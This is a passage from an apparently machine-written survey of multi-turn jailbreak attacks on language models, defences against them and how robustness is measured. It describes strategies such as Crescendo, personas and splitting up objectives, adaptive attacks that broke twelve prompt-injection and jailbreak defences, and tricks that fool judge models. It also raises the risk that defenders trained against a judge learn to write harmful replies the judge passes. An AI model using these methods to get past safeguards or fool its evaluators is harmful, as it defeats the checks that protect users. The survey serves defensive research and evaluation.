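Training also helped the defender recover from a wrong decision. In a separate test on 104 attacks, Ma and colleagues forced the defender to write "comply" before its last reply. The untrained models then usually gave harmful answers, while the trained ones were much safer. When the researchers instead wrote the start of a harmful answer for the defender, the trained Llama model often recovered if the opening was short. The trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one.

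Guo and colleagues argue against optimising only the last turn, because harm builds up over a conversation and the defender will meet situations that such training did not cover. But when Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all turns in their own method, attacks succeeded more often and over-refusal fell, probably because most early turns are easy and harmless, so the defender mainly learned to comply. The two results are compatible because MTSA, Guo and colleagues' method, picks out particular earlier replies and compares where they lead, whereas the experiment in *ShallowDefend* gave credit to every turn.

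### Why conversations cost more

Each reply in a conversation depends on the ones before it, so recorded conversations go out of date as the defender learns. Suppose an update changes one reply in ten. In a five-turn conversation, the chance that the first four replies all stay the same is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In about a third of the recorded conversations, the last message would then follow a history that the updated defender would no longer produce. New conversations solve this problem, but the models have to write them one turn at a time.

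ShallowDefend generates 16 conversations from each script, and each can run to 12,288 tokens after the opening message. One script can take up to about 197,000 tokens, six times as many as 16 single replies at the method's limit of 2,048 tokens each. Ma and colleagues generate 16 conversations per script to make it less likely that all of them end with the same decision, in which case the defender would learn nothing from them.

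Guo and colleagues estimate that MTSA uses 2,158 tokens, compared with 1,792 for training on the last turn alone. They describe this as a 16.96% increase, but it is 20.4% more than last-turn training uses. MTSA uses nearly half of its tokens to continue conversations to their end, because it can't score a reply before then. The same reply can lead to a good ending in one continuation and a bad one in another, so a score based on few continuations is unreliable.

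When Ma and colleagues limited only the total length of a conversation, the defender learned to use up the limit on long answers to the easy early messages, which left no room to answer the difficult ones. They fixed this by limiting each reply separately.

### A moderator that reads the whole conversation

A developer can add a separate moderator model that reads the conversation and warns the defender, instead of retraining the defender. This also works with closed models, and one moderator can serve several defenders. In STREAM, Kuo and colleagues place a small moderator between the user and the defender. If the moderator detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's latest message, and the defender then decides how to answer.

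To train it, Kuo and colleagues collected 2,177 conversations from attacks such as ActorAttack and Chain of Attack on GPT-4 models. Human annotators, who knew the attacker's objective, marked whether each turn showed an intent to attack. If it did, they assigned it to one or more of 37 harm categories and rated its severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to explain these labels, and Kuo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to produce the reasoning and the warning.

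The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with Granite Guardian, the best of the existing moderators they tested, for comparison.

| Defender | Moderator | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 88 | 62 | 100 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Granite Guardian | 64 | 36 | 98 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | STREAM | 18 | 14 | 90 | 40.7 |
| o4-mini | None | 88 | 66 | 100 | 84.7 |
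| o4-mini | Granite Guardian | 68 | 44 | 92 | 68.0 |
| o4-mini | STREAM | 48 | 30 | 86 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | None | 82 | 60 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Granite Guardian | 62 | 56 | 98 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | STREAM | 48 | 32 | 92 | 57.3 |

The paper's headline 51.2% reduction is the relative fall in GPT-4.1's average. The gain comes from the training data, because the same small model without this training left GPT-4.1's average at 79.3%. STREAM helped the other two defenders less, perhaps because they followed its warnings less often. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the worst rating on a ten-point harmfulness scale, so some attacks counted as failures may still have produced harmful content.

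STREAM protected GPT-4.1 well against Crescendo, which the paper doesn't list among STREAM's training sources, but hardly at all against X-Teaming. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with SafeMTData. Training Llama-3-8B on it reduced Crescendo's success rate from 60.0% to 12.0%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. One reason may be that X-Teaming makes so many attempts. If it used ten independent plans per objective against STREAM, each plan would need only a 21% chance of success for there to be a 90% chance that at least one succeeded. The moderator could therefore stop most conversations and still fail on most objectives.

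Kuo and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. They tested general ability with exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and GPT-4.1's MMLU score fell from 91.3% to 87.2%. Needless warnings may have caused some of this drop, since the moderator is instructed to raise an alert whenever it is in doubt. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, left another moderator, Llama Guard, out of its main analysis because it rejected 47.2% of a set of harmless tasks.

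### At which turn should the defender refuse?

A defender that refuses at the first hint of suspicion turns away many harmless users, but if it waits for an explicit request, it may already have given away the answer in pieces. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping at the earliest turn where the next reply, combined with the conversation so far, would give the user enough to carry out the harm.

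To find this turn, a moderator has to read the defender's draft reply as well as the user's message. In the detective-novel example, a request for an apology note looks innocent, and a note without a name would be harmless. The doctor's signature reveals the murderer only because an earlier reply had narrowed the suspects to two. A moderator like STREAM issues its warning before the defender writes anything, so it has to predict what the reply will contain.

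Shen and colleagues built a dataset in which attacks branch into different continuations, and labeled the earliest turn that enables harm. The dataset also includes harmless conversations that closely resemble the attacks, so their monitor, TurnGate, can't do well by reacting to the topic alone. They report that TurnGate detects harmful intent much better than earlier methods, refuses few harmless users, and works across different attackers and defenders.

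Defenders can learn the timing themselves if they train on more than the last turn. *TRACE* (2026) makes a training example from each user message in a conversation, together with the history up to that point. The defender looks for signs of an attack, weighs a harmful explanation of the conversation against a harmless one, and chooses an action. Its reward depends partly on whether its reply matches the correct action for that turn. He et al. also used their analysis of which turns matter to train a defender. They included both turns that carry a hidden risk and turns that ask for harm directly, and report a better balance between safety and usefulness.

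The average turn at which a defence first steps in can be a misleading measure of speed, because it leaves out conversations where the defence never steps in. A filter that stops five attacks out of 100, all at the first turn, looks faster than one that stops 90 at the third. *HRGuard* (2026), which covers conversations about manipulating people in relationships, reports this average for its filter and, to account for the problem, also reports an early-stop rate as a share of all the conversations tested.

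## How is a defender's robustness measured?

Researchers measure robustness by attacking a defender and reporting how often the attacks succeed. The result depends on who attacks, how many tries they get, what counts as a success and how often the judge scoring the attacks is wrong, so the same defender can look safe in one test and weak in another. A defender also has to stay useful, and measuring that requires separate tests on harmless requests.

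### Choosing the attackers

The test that requires the fewest resources sends every defender the same fixed set of prompts. Other researchers can repeat it exactly, but it gives little evidence of how well a new defender resists attacks written for it.

Testing a defender against an attacker that took no part in its training better shows whether the protection carries over to other attacks. It often carries over poorly, as it did from XGuard-Train to ActorAttack. Cross-play also tests for this. These attackers are still generic, because none was designed to target the particular defence.

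An adaptive attacker changes its method to suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim of robustness is convincing only if the defence holds against attackers who know how it works and have ample resources to break it. Human experts adapt well, as the red-teamers who broke CYGNET did, but they are expensive, differ in skill, and never attack two defenders in exactly the same way.

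### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The table gives the success rates of the automated adaptive attacks, in per cent.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95 |
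| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90 each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71 |
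| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76, or 95 if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks were much less successful. Those from a public test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on the same set. Against MELON, the attack did well without any knowledge of the defence, and with full knowledge of its design it overcame most of the remaining protection.

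Of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection (planted instructions). Nasr and colleagues used different test sets for different defences, so the table doesn't rank them. They also gave their attackers many tries. One attacker had 32 sessions of five tries each for every target, and they scored each session by its best try. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often a single try would work.

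More than 500 people took part in a red-teaming contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of these challenges, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The comparison favors the humans because a challenge counted as beaten if any one participant beat it.

Three of the 12 defences trained a model on a fixed collection of attacks, and all three failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same thing happened with image classifiers, where only training against freshly optimised attacks gave real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. This supports co-training over fixed datasets, but it doesn't show that co-training is enough. Data Sentinel is the closest of the 12 to co-training, because its developers trained the detector in a game against an adapting attacker,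 but it also failed in every case.

At most, a test of this kind can show that capable people tried hard to break a defence and failed, which does not prove that the defence is robust.

### What counts as one success?

Suppose researchers test a defender on 100 objectives, with five conversations per objective and four turns per conversation. The judge finds 60 of the 2,000 replies harmful. These harmful replies occur in 40 conversations, which cover 25 objectives. For two of the objectives, all five conversations contain at least one harmful reply.

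| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 60 of 2,000 | 3% |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 40 of 500 | 8% |
| Objectives reached at least once in five attempts | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| Objectives reached in all five attempts | 2 of 100 | 2% |

Papers have called several of these figures the attack success rate. The rate per reply is the easiest to misread, because it falls if the test includes more harmless opening turns, even when the same number of conversations contain a harmful reply. *TRACE* proves that the share of conversations with a harmful reply can't be higher than the rate per reply multiplied by the number of turns. Here the limit is 3% × 4 = 12%, and the actual share is 8% because some conversations contain more than one harmful reply.

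Counting an objective as reached after one success is a suitable way to measure the risk from an attacker who needs the information only once. Someone who wants a recipe, for example, may find an attack that works one time in five good enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also counts the objectives on which every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. A developer who wants to reproduce and fix a failure would prefer an attack that works every time.

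### From one attempt to fifty

A success rate means little without the number of tries behind it. Suppose that a defender gives harmful content in 2% of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent 2% chance, the attacker succeeds at least once in 50 attempts with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

Suppose instead that the defender always fails on the same 2% of objectives and never on the others. The share of objectives reached then stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. Many intermediate cases are possible. For example, if one objective in ten has a 20% chance of being reached on each attempt and the rest have none, the average success rate per attempt is again 2%, but after 50 attempts the attacker has reached almost 10% of objectives.

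A test with one attempt per objective gives about 2% in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to repeat attempts on the same objective. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) similarly sends each individual attack several times in fresh conversations and records the share that succeeds.

In general, if objective *i* has a chance θ_i of success per attempt, the expected success rate within *N* attempts is the average over all objectives of

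$$1 - (1 - \theta_i)^N.$$

This rate is usually written ASR@*N*. Measuring it directly for large *N* is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate it from a smaller number of attempts *n*. They assume that the chances θ_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive the approximation

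$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

α comes from fitting the curve to the observed successes. It is small when many objectives have a chance of success very close to zero. If an attacker has reached 80% of objectives after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 92% after 1,000. If α is 0.1, it predicts only 84%, because most of the remaining objectives are nearly impossible to reach.

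The method used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not describe an attacker that learns from its failures. The fitted α applies only to one combination of attacker, defender, judge and set of objectives.

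Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to a request did worse than ADV-LLM with one attempt but better with 15. The same could happen with defenders. A defender that fails rarely, but on any objective, may look safer after one attempt than a defender that always fails, but only on a few objectives. After a hundred attempts, the first may look much less safe than the second.

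Unequal budgets have made some published comparisons misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of objectives against a Llama 2 model and an older one succeeded on 31%. The new attack drew 392 replies per objective and counted as a success if any was harmful, while the older one was judged on a single reply. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

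They then sent each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times, using a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study with the same requests and about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, though with a different judge. Repeating the plain request is therefore a strong baseline, and a new attack should have to beat it with the same number of tries.

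Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model answered it. A defender that answers a harmless request loses points for behaving correctly, so evaluators need to check the requests as carefully as the count.

In multi-turn tests, the attacker's budget also includes how the defender's replies are divided among conversations. An attacker allowed 50 replies can use them in 50 single-message conversations, ten five-turn conversations, or one long conversation, and these are different tests. Attempts within one conversation are not independent, because the earlier ones remain in the defender's context. Rules about restarting also matter, as they did for ActorBreaker in MT-JailBench.

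### The turn of the first failure

Two defenders can fail in the same share of conversations but at very different times. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, keeps this information. Here a conversation "survives" until the defender's first harmful reply. The *hazard* λ_j is the chance that the defender fails at turn *j* if it has not failed before. The chance of surviving beyond turn *k* is

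$$S(k) = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_k).$$

Suppose one defender fails at the first turn in 40% of conversations and never afterwards, while another has a 9.7% chance of failing at each turn if it has not already failed. In a five-turn test, both have an attack success rate of 40%. In a ten-turn test, the first defender's rate is still 40%, but the second's rises to 64%. Capping conversation length would therefore reduce failures only for the second defender.

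Many conversations are *censored*, meaning that they end before the defender fails, because they reach the turn limit or the attacker gives up. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each conversation for as long as it lasted. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn and the attacker then abandons 30 of the remaining 90. If 6 of the last 60 fail at the second turn, the hazard is 10% at both turns and survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Counting 16 failures in 100 conversations would give 84%, which is too optimistic because the 30 abandoned conversations were never tested at the second turn.

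The method assumes that the abandoned conversations would have gone like the others, which may not be true in a jailbreak test. Attackers probably give up most often when the defender refuses firmly, and then the method makes the defender look weaker than it is. Researchers can avoid this by running every conversation to the same limit.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses survival curves to track unsafe replies from models that process both images and text. Conversations last up to ten turns, and a defender fails when a reply scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. The untrained models' curves fell quickly, often below 50%, while the curves of models trained with the paper's method stayed higher on every test set at both model sizes. The failure threshold is strict, since even a reply that scores 1 counts as a failure, but the trained models kept their advantage when the researchers changed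 it.

The largest study of this kind, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), measures whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, rather than whether they produce harmful output. It analysed 36,951 turns from nine models. Each model first answered a question correctly, then received up to eight follow-up messages pressing it to change its answer. The risk of giving in rose sharply when a message differed a lot in meaning from the previous one. However, models were less likely to give in at the next turn when the conversation had already changed a lot in total.

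Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that the language models adapt to changes that did not make them fail. Selection could also explain the result, because only long conversations can build up a large total of changes, and those conversations are probably about questions on which the model was hard to sway. The paper's simplest statistical models predicted failure well enough to flag most failing conversations several turns early, with few false alarms. A similar monitor for harmful replies could warn a developer before the defender produces one, but it would need its own data, because giving up a correct answer and giving harmful help are different failures.

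The shape of the hazard can also differ between models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), models in a simulated test of patience could eat or keep waiting for 20 minutes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly failed in the first two or three minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B's hazard peaked at the beginning and again near the end. If hazards for harmful replies vary as much, a short test could miss most of one defender's failures and catch nearly all of another's.

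### Guarantees for a whole conversation

Some researchers try to calculate a limit on the risk instead of only reporting test results. This is called *certification*. How useful a certificate is depends on which conversations it covers.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, test defenders on randomly sampled conversations. They point out that 20 test conversations of five messages contain 100 messages, which could be combined into 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences of five. Their method, C3LLM, links messages with similar meanings and samples sequences by following the links. In one version, the next message tends to be closer to the objective if the defender has answered and further away if it has refused. A judge then marks each conversation as harmful or not.

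The method turns the count into a range for the true probability using the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is reliable even for small samples and rare events. For example, if none of 50 sampled conversations is harmful, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of one in 15. For the worst model that Wang and colleagues tested, the lower end of the interval was 70%.

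Such an interval holds only for conversations drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover a cleverer attacker. It also reflects any mistakes the judge makes. Well-trained defenders give harmful replies so rarely that random sampling usually finds none, and the lower bound is then zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for single prompts. Its method steers the model's text towards harmful outputs and uses them to calculate a higher lower bound that is still valid.

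A stronger kind of certificate would hold for the worst attacker of a given type. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) consider a defender that stays safe with at least 95% probability at each turn, whatever the attacker does. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten turns is then only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and it falls to 36% for 20 turns and 8% for 50.

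They improve on this by sorting the states of a conversation into four groups and estimating how likely the defender is to stay safe within a group and when the conversation moves between groups. The table compares the resulting bounds with how often three of their six models stayed safe in attacks that resembled Crescendo. All figures are percentages.

| Defender | Bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
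|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 | 78 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 74 | 28 | 58 |
| Vicuna-7B | 28 | 46 | 8 | 30 |

The measured figures are above the bounds, as they should be, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover these attacks. It covers only messages that differ from a given message by a few characters (five in the main tests), while Crescendo changes the entire content of its messages. The bounds also rest on estimates from 100 samples per group, and the groups come from safe conversations, so an attacker could lead the defender into a state that none of them represents. Even where it applies, a guarantee that GPT-4o stays safe in at least 32% of ten-turn conversations is too weak to rely on.

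### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let *q* be the true share of harmful replies, *c* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate *m* is then

$$m = c\,q + f\,(1-q).$$

If 5% of replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, the measured rate of harmful replies is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate. This happens even though the judge classifies about 95% of replies correctly. More than half of the flagged replies are safe because safe replies are so much more common.

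The error also makes progress look smaller. If better training cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, the rate measured by the same judge is 5.85%, so an 80% reduction looks like a 37% reduction.

When *c* and *f* are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction:

$$q = \frac{m - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.05.$$

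Researchers have to estimate *c* and *f* by having people label a sample of replies. Suppose they check 100 safe replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The true value of *f* could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6% and 11.3%. The correction gives a true rate of 8.6% if *f* is 1.6%, and a negative number, which is treated as zero, if *f* is 11.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability with small samples, and adds that checks can reveal a poor judge but can't fully make up for one. Researchers therefore need a large sample of labelled safe replies to support a claim of a low attack success rate.

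A judge can also make different mistakes with different defenders. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two defenders both give harmful replies 50% of the time and the judge is right about each defender's replies 80% of the time, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first defender's harmful replies and 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. In practice, other researchers found that two of their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

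Wrong flags are a much more serious problem when an attacker can make repeated attempts. If an attack stops at the first flagged reply and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies independently, a perfectly safe defender has a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag in ten replies and a 92% chance in 50. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, so this chance grows more slowly. Measuring success rates after many attempts still requires a more accurate judge than measuring them after one, or a person who checks every success, as Nasr and colleagues did.

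### Can a reply trick the judge?

The correction treats errors as accidental, but an attacker or defender that learns from a judge's scores may find the judge's weaknesses and produce errors systematically. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a test of how easily text can trick a judge model. It takes a bad answer to a task, alters it in one of 15 ways, and checks whether the judge now rates it more highly. The study also covers eight defences and 13 models.

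The most effective attack combined several simple tricks. On translation tasks, in an average of 94.55% of cases across four judges, it raised the score by more than any real improvement in the answer could explain, counting even the smallest increase. When the judges had to choose between the bad answer and a good one, they failed to choose the good one 51.06% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. More elaborate attacks did not generally work better, and models that reason before answering were not consistently harder to trick. A commercial judge from Alibaba resisted the standard attacks but not specially optimised ones with long endings.

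Defending the judge also interfered with normal evaluation. Splitting the text into unusual pieces before passing it to the judge cut the attacks' success rate to 16.8%, but preserved only 29.7% of the judge's normal scoring. Using another language model to detect manipulation left 27.3% of attacks successful and wrongly rejected a third of the honest answers.

RobustJudge tests judges of translations, summaries, computer code and factual answers, so its rates don't apply directly to judges of harm. The defender in an ordinary jailbreak test also has no incentive to trick the judge. The danger is greater in training, where a defender rewarded by a judge could learn to write harmful replies that the judge passes as safe, and an attacker could learn to ask for safe replies that the judge flags as harmful. Scoring the finished defender with a different judge, as several of the co-training papers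 did, catches only the tricks that don't also fool the second judge.

### Needless refusals and lost ability

A defender that refuses everything gets a perfect score on every measure described so far. Researchers therefore report how many harmless requests a defender refuses, but this figure depends heavily on which requests are used. For example, the Llama defender trained with *ShallowDefend*'s rule had a refusal rate on XSB more than twice its rate on XSTest. Both sets are useful for comparing defenders, but their requests are chosen to look unsafe, so researchers need a sample of ordinary requests to measure how often an ordinary user would meet a needless refusal.

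Measured robustness also depends on how a refusal is defined. Some replies are hard to classify, such as those that answer half of a question or give only a warning and general advice. The change from the untrained model is therefore more informative than the final figure, as it was for AdvGame and AdvGRPO.

Tests of a defender meant for conversations should include harmless conversations, some of which resemble attacks in topic and structure. If a defender needlessly refuses 2% of harmless messages, and the refusals are independent, 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations will contain at least one refusal. Single-message tests would also fail to detect a defender that becomes more likely to refuse harmless messages just because a conversation about a sensitive topic has gone on for a long time.

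Suppose one defender lets through 10% of attacks and refuses 20% of harmless requests, while another lets through 20% and refuses 5%. Which is better depends on how dangerous the content is and how many users are harmless. If the defences have an adjustable threshold, as most filters do, researchers can set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests and then compare the attack success rates. Without this step, a developer can make almost any filter look robust by making it stricter. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past filters looked so ordinary that the filters could not have caught them without many more false alarms. They also found that the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

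Training can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. Researchers usually check for this with tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, but these can miss losses that users would notice, such as the decline in following ordinary instructions after self-play without examples of helpful replies. It would also be useful to test whether a conversational defender can still use information from much earlier in a harmless conversation, since training it to be wary of long conversations might weaken this ability.

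### How certain is the measured rate?

Suppose researchers make ten attempts at each of 100 objectives, and 20% of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 20% ± 2.5 points. But some objectives are easier than others, so attempts at the same objective tend to have the same result, and the tenth attempt at an easy objective adds little to what the first nine showed.

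Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if attempts at the same objective are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if they always have the same result. With *n* attempts per objective, the information in the data equals that of

$$\frac{\text{total attempts}}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. If ρ is 0.5 in the example, the 1,000 attempts are worth only about 182, and the interval widens to ± 5.8 points. If ρ is 1, they are worth 100, and it widens to ± 7.8 points. More attempts per objective would hardly help then, while more objectives would.

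Researchers can get a correct interval by treating each objective, with all its attempts, as one unit. For example, they can draw whole objectives at random from the data many times, calculate the rate each time, and measure how much it varies. Li, Krishnan and Padman make a related adjustment in one of their analyses by grouping turns from the same conversation. A jailbreak test with several conversations per objective would have to group the data by objective instead.

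Two defenders should face the same objectives so that they can be compared on each one. Suppose attacks achieve 30 of 100 objectives against one defender and 20 against another. If the 20 are all among the 30, the defenders differ on ten objectives and the second is better on all ten, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tests. If the 20 and the 30 don't overlap, the defenders differ on 50 objectives and the second is better on 30 of them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in five tests.

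These intervals describe one finished defender. To show that one training method is better than another, researchers also have to account for differences between training runs, which were large in some of the AdvGRPO experiments. Testing a single run with thousands of attacks would give a narrow interval, but that interval would not include this variation.

### What a report has to state

Readers can compare two defenders only if the report gives the following for both:

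- which version of the model the researchers tested, with its hidden instructions, filters and randomness setting;
- what the attacker could see, whether it knew the defence and adapted to it, and whether the defender had trained against it;
- where the objectives came from, and how they were checked for harmfulness and for overlap with the training data;
- the largest number of turns per conversation and conversations per objective, and whether the attacker could go back or start again;
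- whether the success rate counts replies, conversations or objectives, and how many successes an objective needs;
- which judge the researchers used, which replies it read, and how often it was wrong about each defender and each attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend;
- how many harmless requests and conversations the defender refused, and how its general ability changed;
- confidence intervals that group attempts by objective, and the number of training runs.

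## How well do current models withstand attacks over several turns?

Multi-turn attacks succeeded against every closed model in a 2026 study by the networking company Cisco, with success rates from 8% to 88%. Cisco tested the models without the extra filters and account monitoring that companies often add to their products. Attackers have also got past the safeguards of finished products, sometimes at very little cost.

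### Fifteen closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports two tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the first, each model received 2,006 adversarial prompts as single messages, 30,090 in all. In the second, an attacker that could adapt to the models' replies made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for eight of the models.

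| Model | Single prompts succeeded | Multi-turn attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

The models rank very differently on the two tests. GPT-5.4 failed about a twelfth as often as Nova 2 Lite in the single-message test, but three times as often in the multi-turn test. A company that chose between them by their single-message results would pick the model that failed more often over several turns.

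Four other Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%. Each model faced an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, so the margin of error at these rates is roughly three percentage points, or more if attacks in the same conversation tend to have the same result. The differences between these models are therefore too small to rank them reliably.

The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 failed about half as often as the full model in the multi-turn test. They may be more cautious, or they may have been unable to follow some of the attacks, as GPT-3.5 was in the tests by Gibbs and colleagues.

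### Do the two rates measure the same thing?

The single-message rate is the share of prompts that succeeded, and the multi-turn rate is the share of "attacks" that succeeded. An average conversation contains 4.8 attacks. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, while SC Media's report on the study refers to the 6,986 attacks as prompts. Under either definition, the multi-turn rate is not the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

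The share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once is probably higher than the share of attacks that succeeded. If each conversation with Nova 2 Lite contained the average number of attacks, its rate of 7.89% could mean that the attacker succeeded in anywhere from 8% of conversations, if the successes were concentrated in the same few, to 38%, if each success was in a different one. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives a range of 25% to 100%.

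The two tests also seem to use different objectives. Cisco reports different categories for the two tests. It says it used the same prompts for every model, but it doesn't say whether each objective appeared in both formats.

Against Amazon's three Nova models, attacks succeeded 26 to 35 points less often over several turns than in a single turn. An attacker who may send several messages can always begin with the best single message and stop if it works, so with the same objectives and equally good messages, the multi-turn rate should be at least as high as the single-turn rate. The tests most likely differed in their objectives, the quality of their attacks, or what they counted. Such differences could also partly explain why the multi-turn rates were higher for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so those increases don't measure how much extra turns help an attacker.

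Comparisons between models within one test are more reliable, because all the models faced the same harness. But the rates don't estimate how often real misuse succeeds. Cisco chose some prompts because they had worked well before, and Conley and Chang warn against reading the results as real-world frequencies. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from Cisco's data without rechecking them, and they give no error rate for the judges.

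### Reasoning helped Grok

Turning on reasoning mode made Grok 4.1 Fast much less vulnerable to attack, one of the largest effects in the study. Cisco's figures show that the attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% for multi-turn attacks and from 34.15% to 23.98% for single prompts. SC Media reported this correctly, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that reasoning mode made Grok much more vulnerable.

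This is the study's cleanest comparison, since only one setting changed. Conley and Chang argue that developers should publish how such settings affect safety, because users often can't see which setting a product runs on. The result may not hold for other models, since reasoning made Liu and colleagues' Llama defenders easier to attack.

### Which attacks worked, and on what?

Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies: adopting a persona, using ambiguous context, rephrasing a refused request, splitting up the objective, and escalating gradually as Crescendo does. Across all 15 models, success rates ranged only from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for personas. The models differed much more than the strategies did. For each strategy, the most vulnerable model failed at least 79 percentage points more often than the least vulnerable one.

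Crescendo was the strongest of five attacks on GPT-4o when Zhang and colleagues gave them equal budgets. It came last in Cisco's tests, perhaps because of how Cisco carried it out or because the models were newer. A low success rate for a named strategy is therefore weak evidence that a model resists every version of it.

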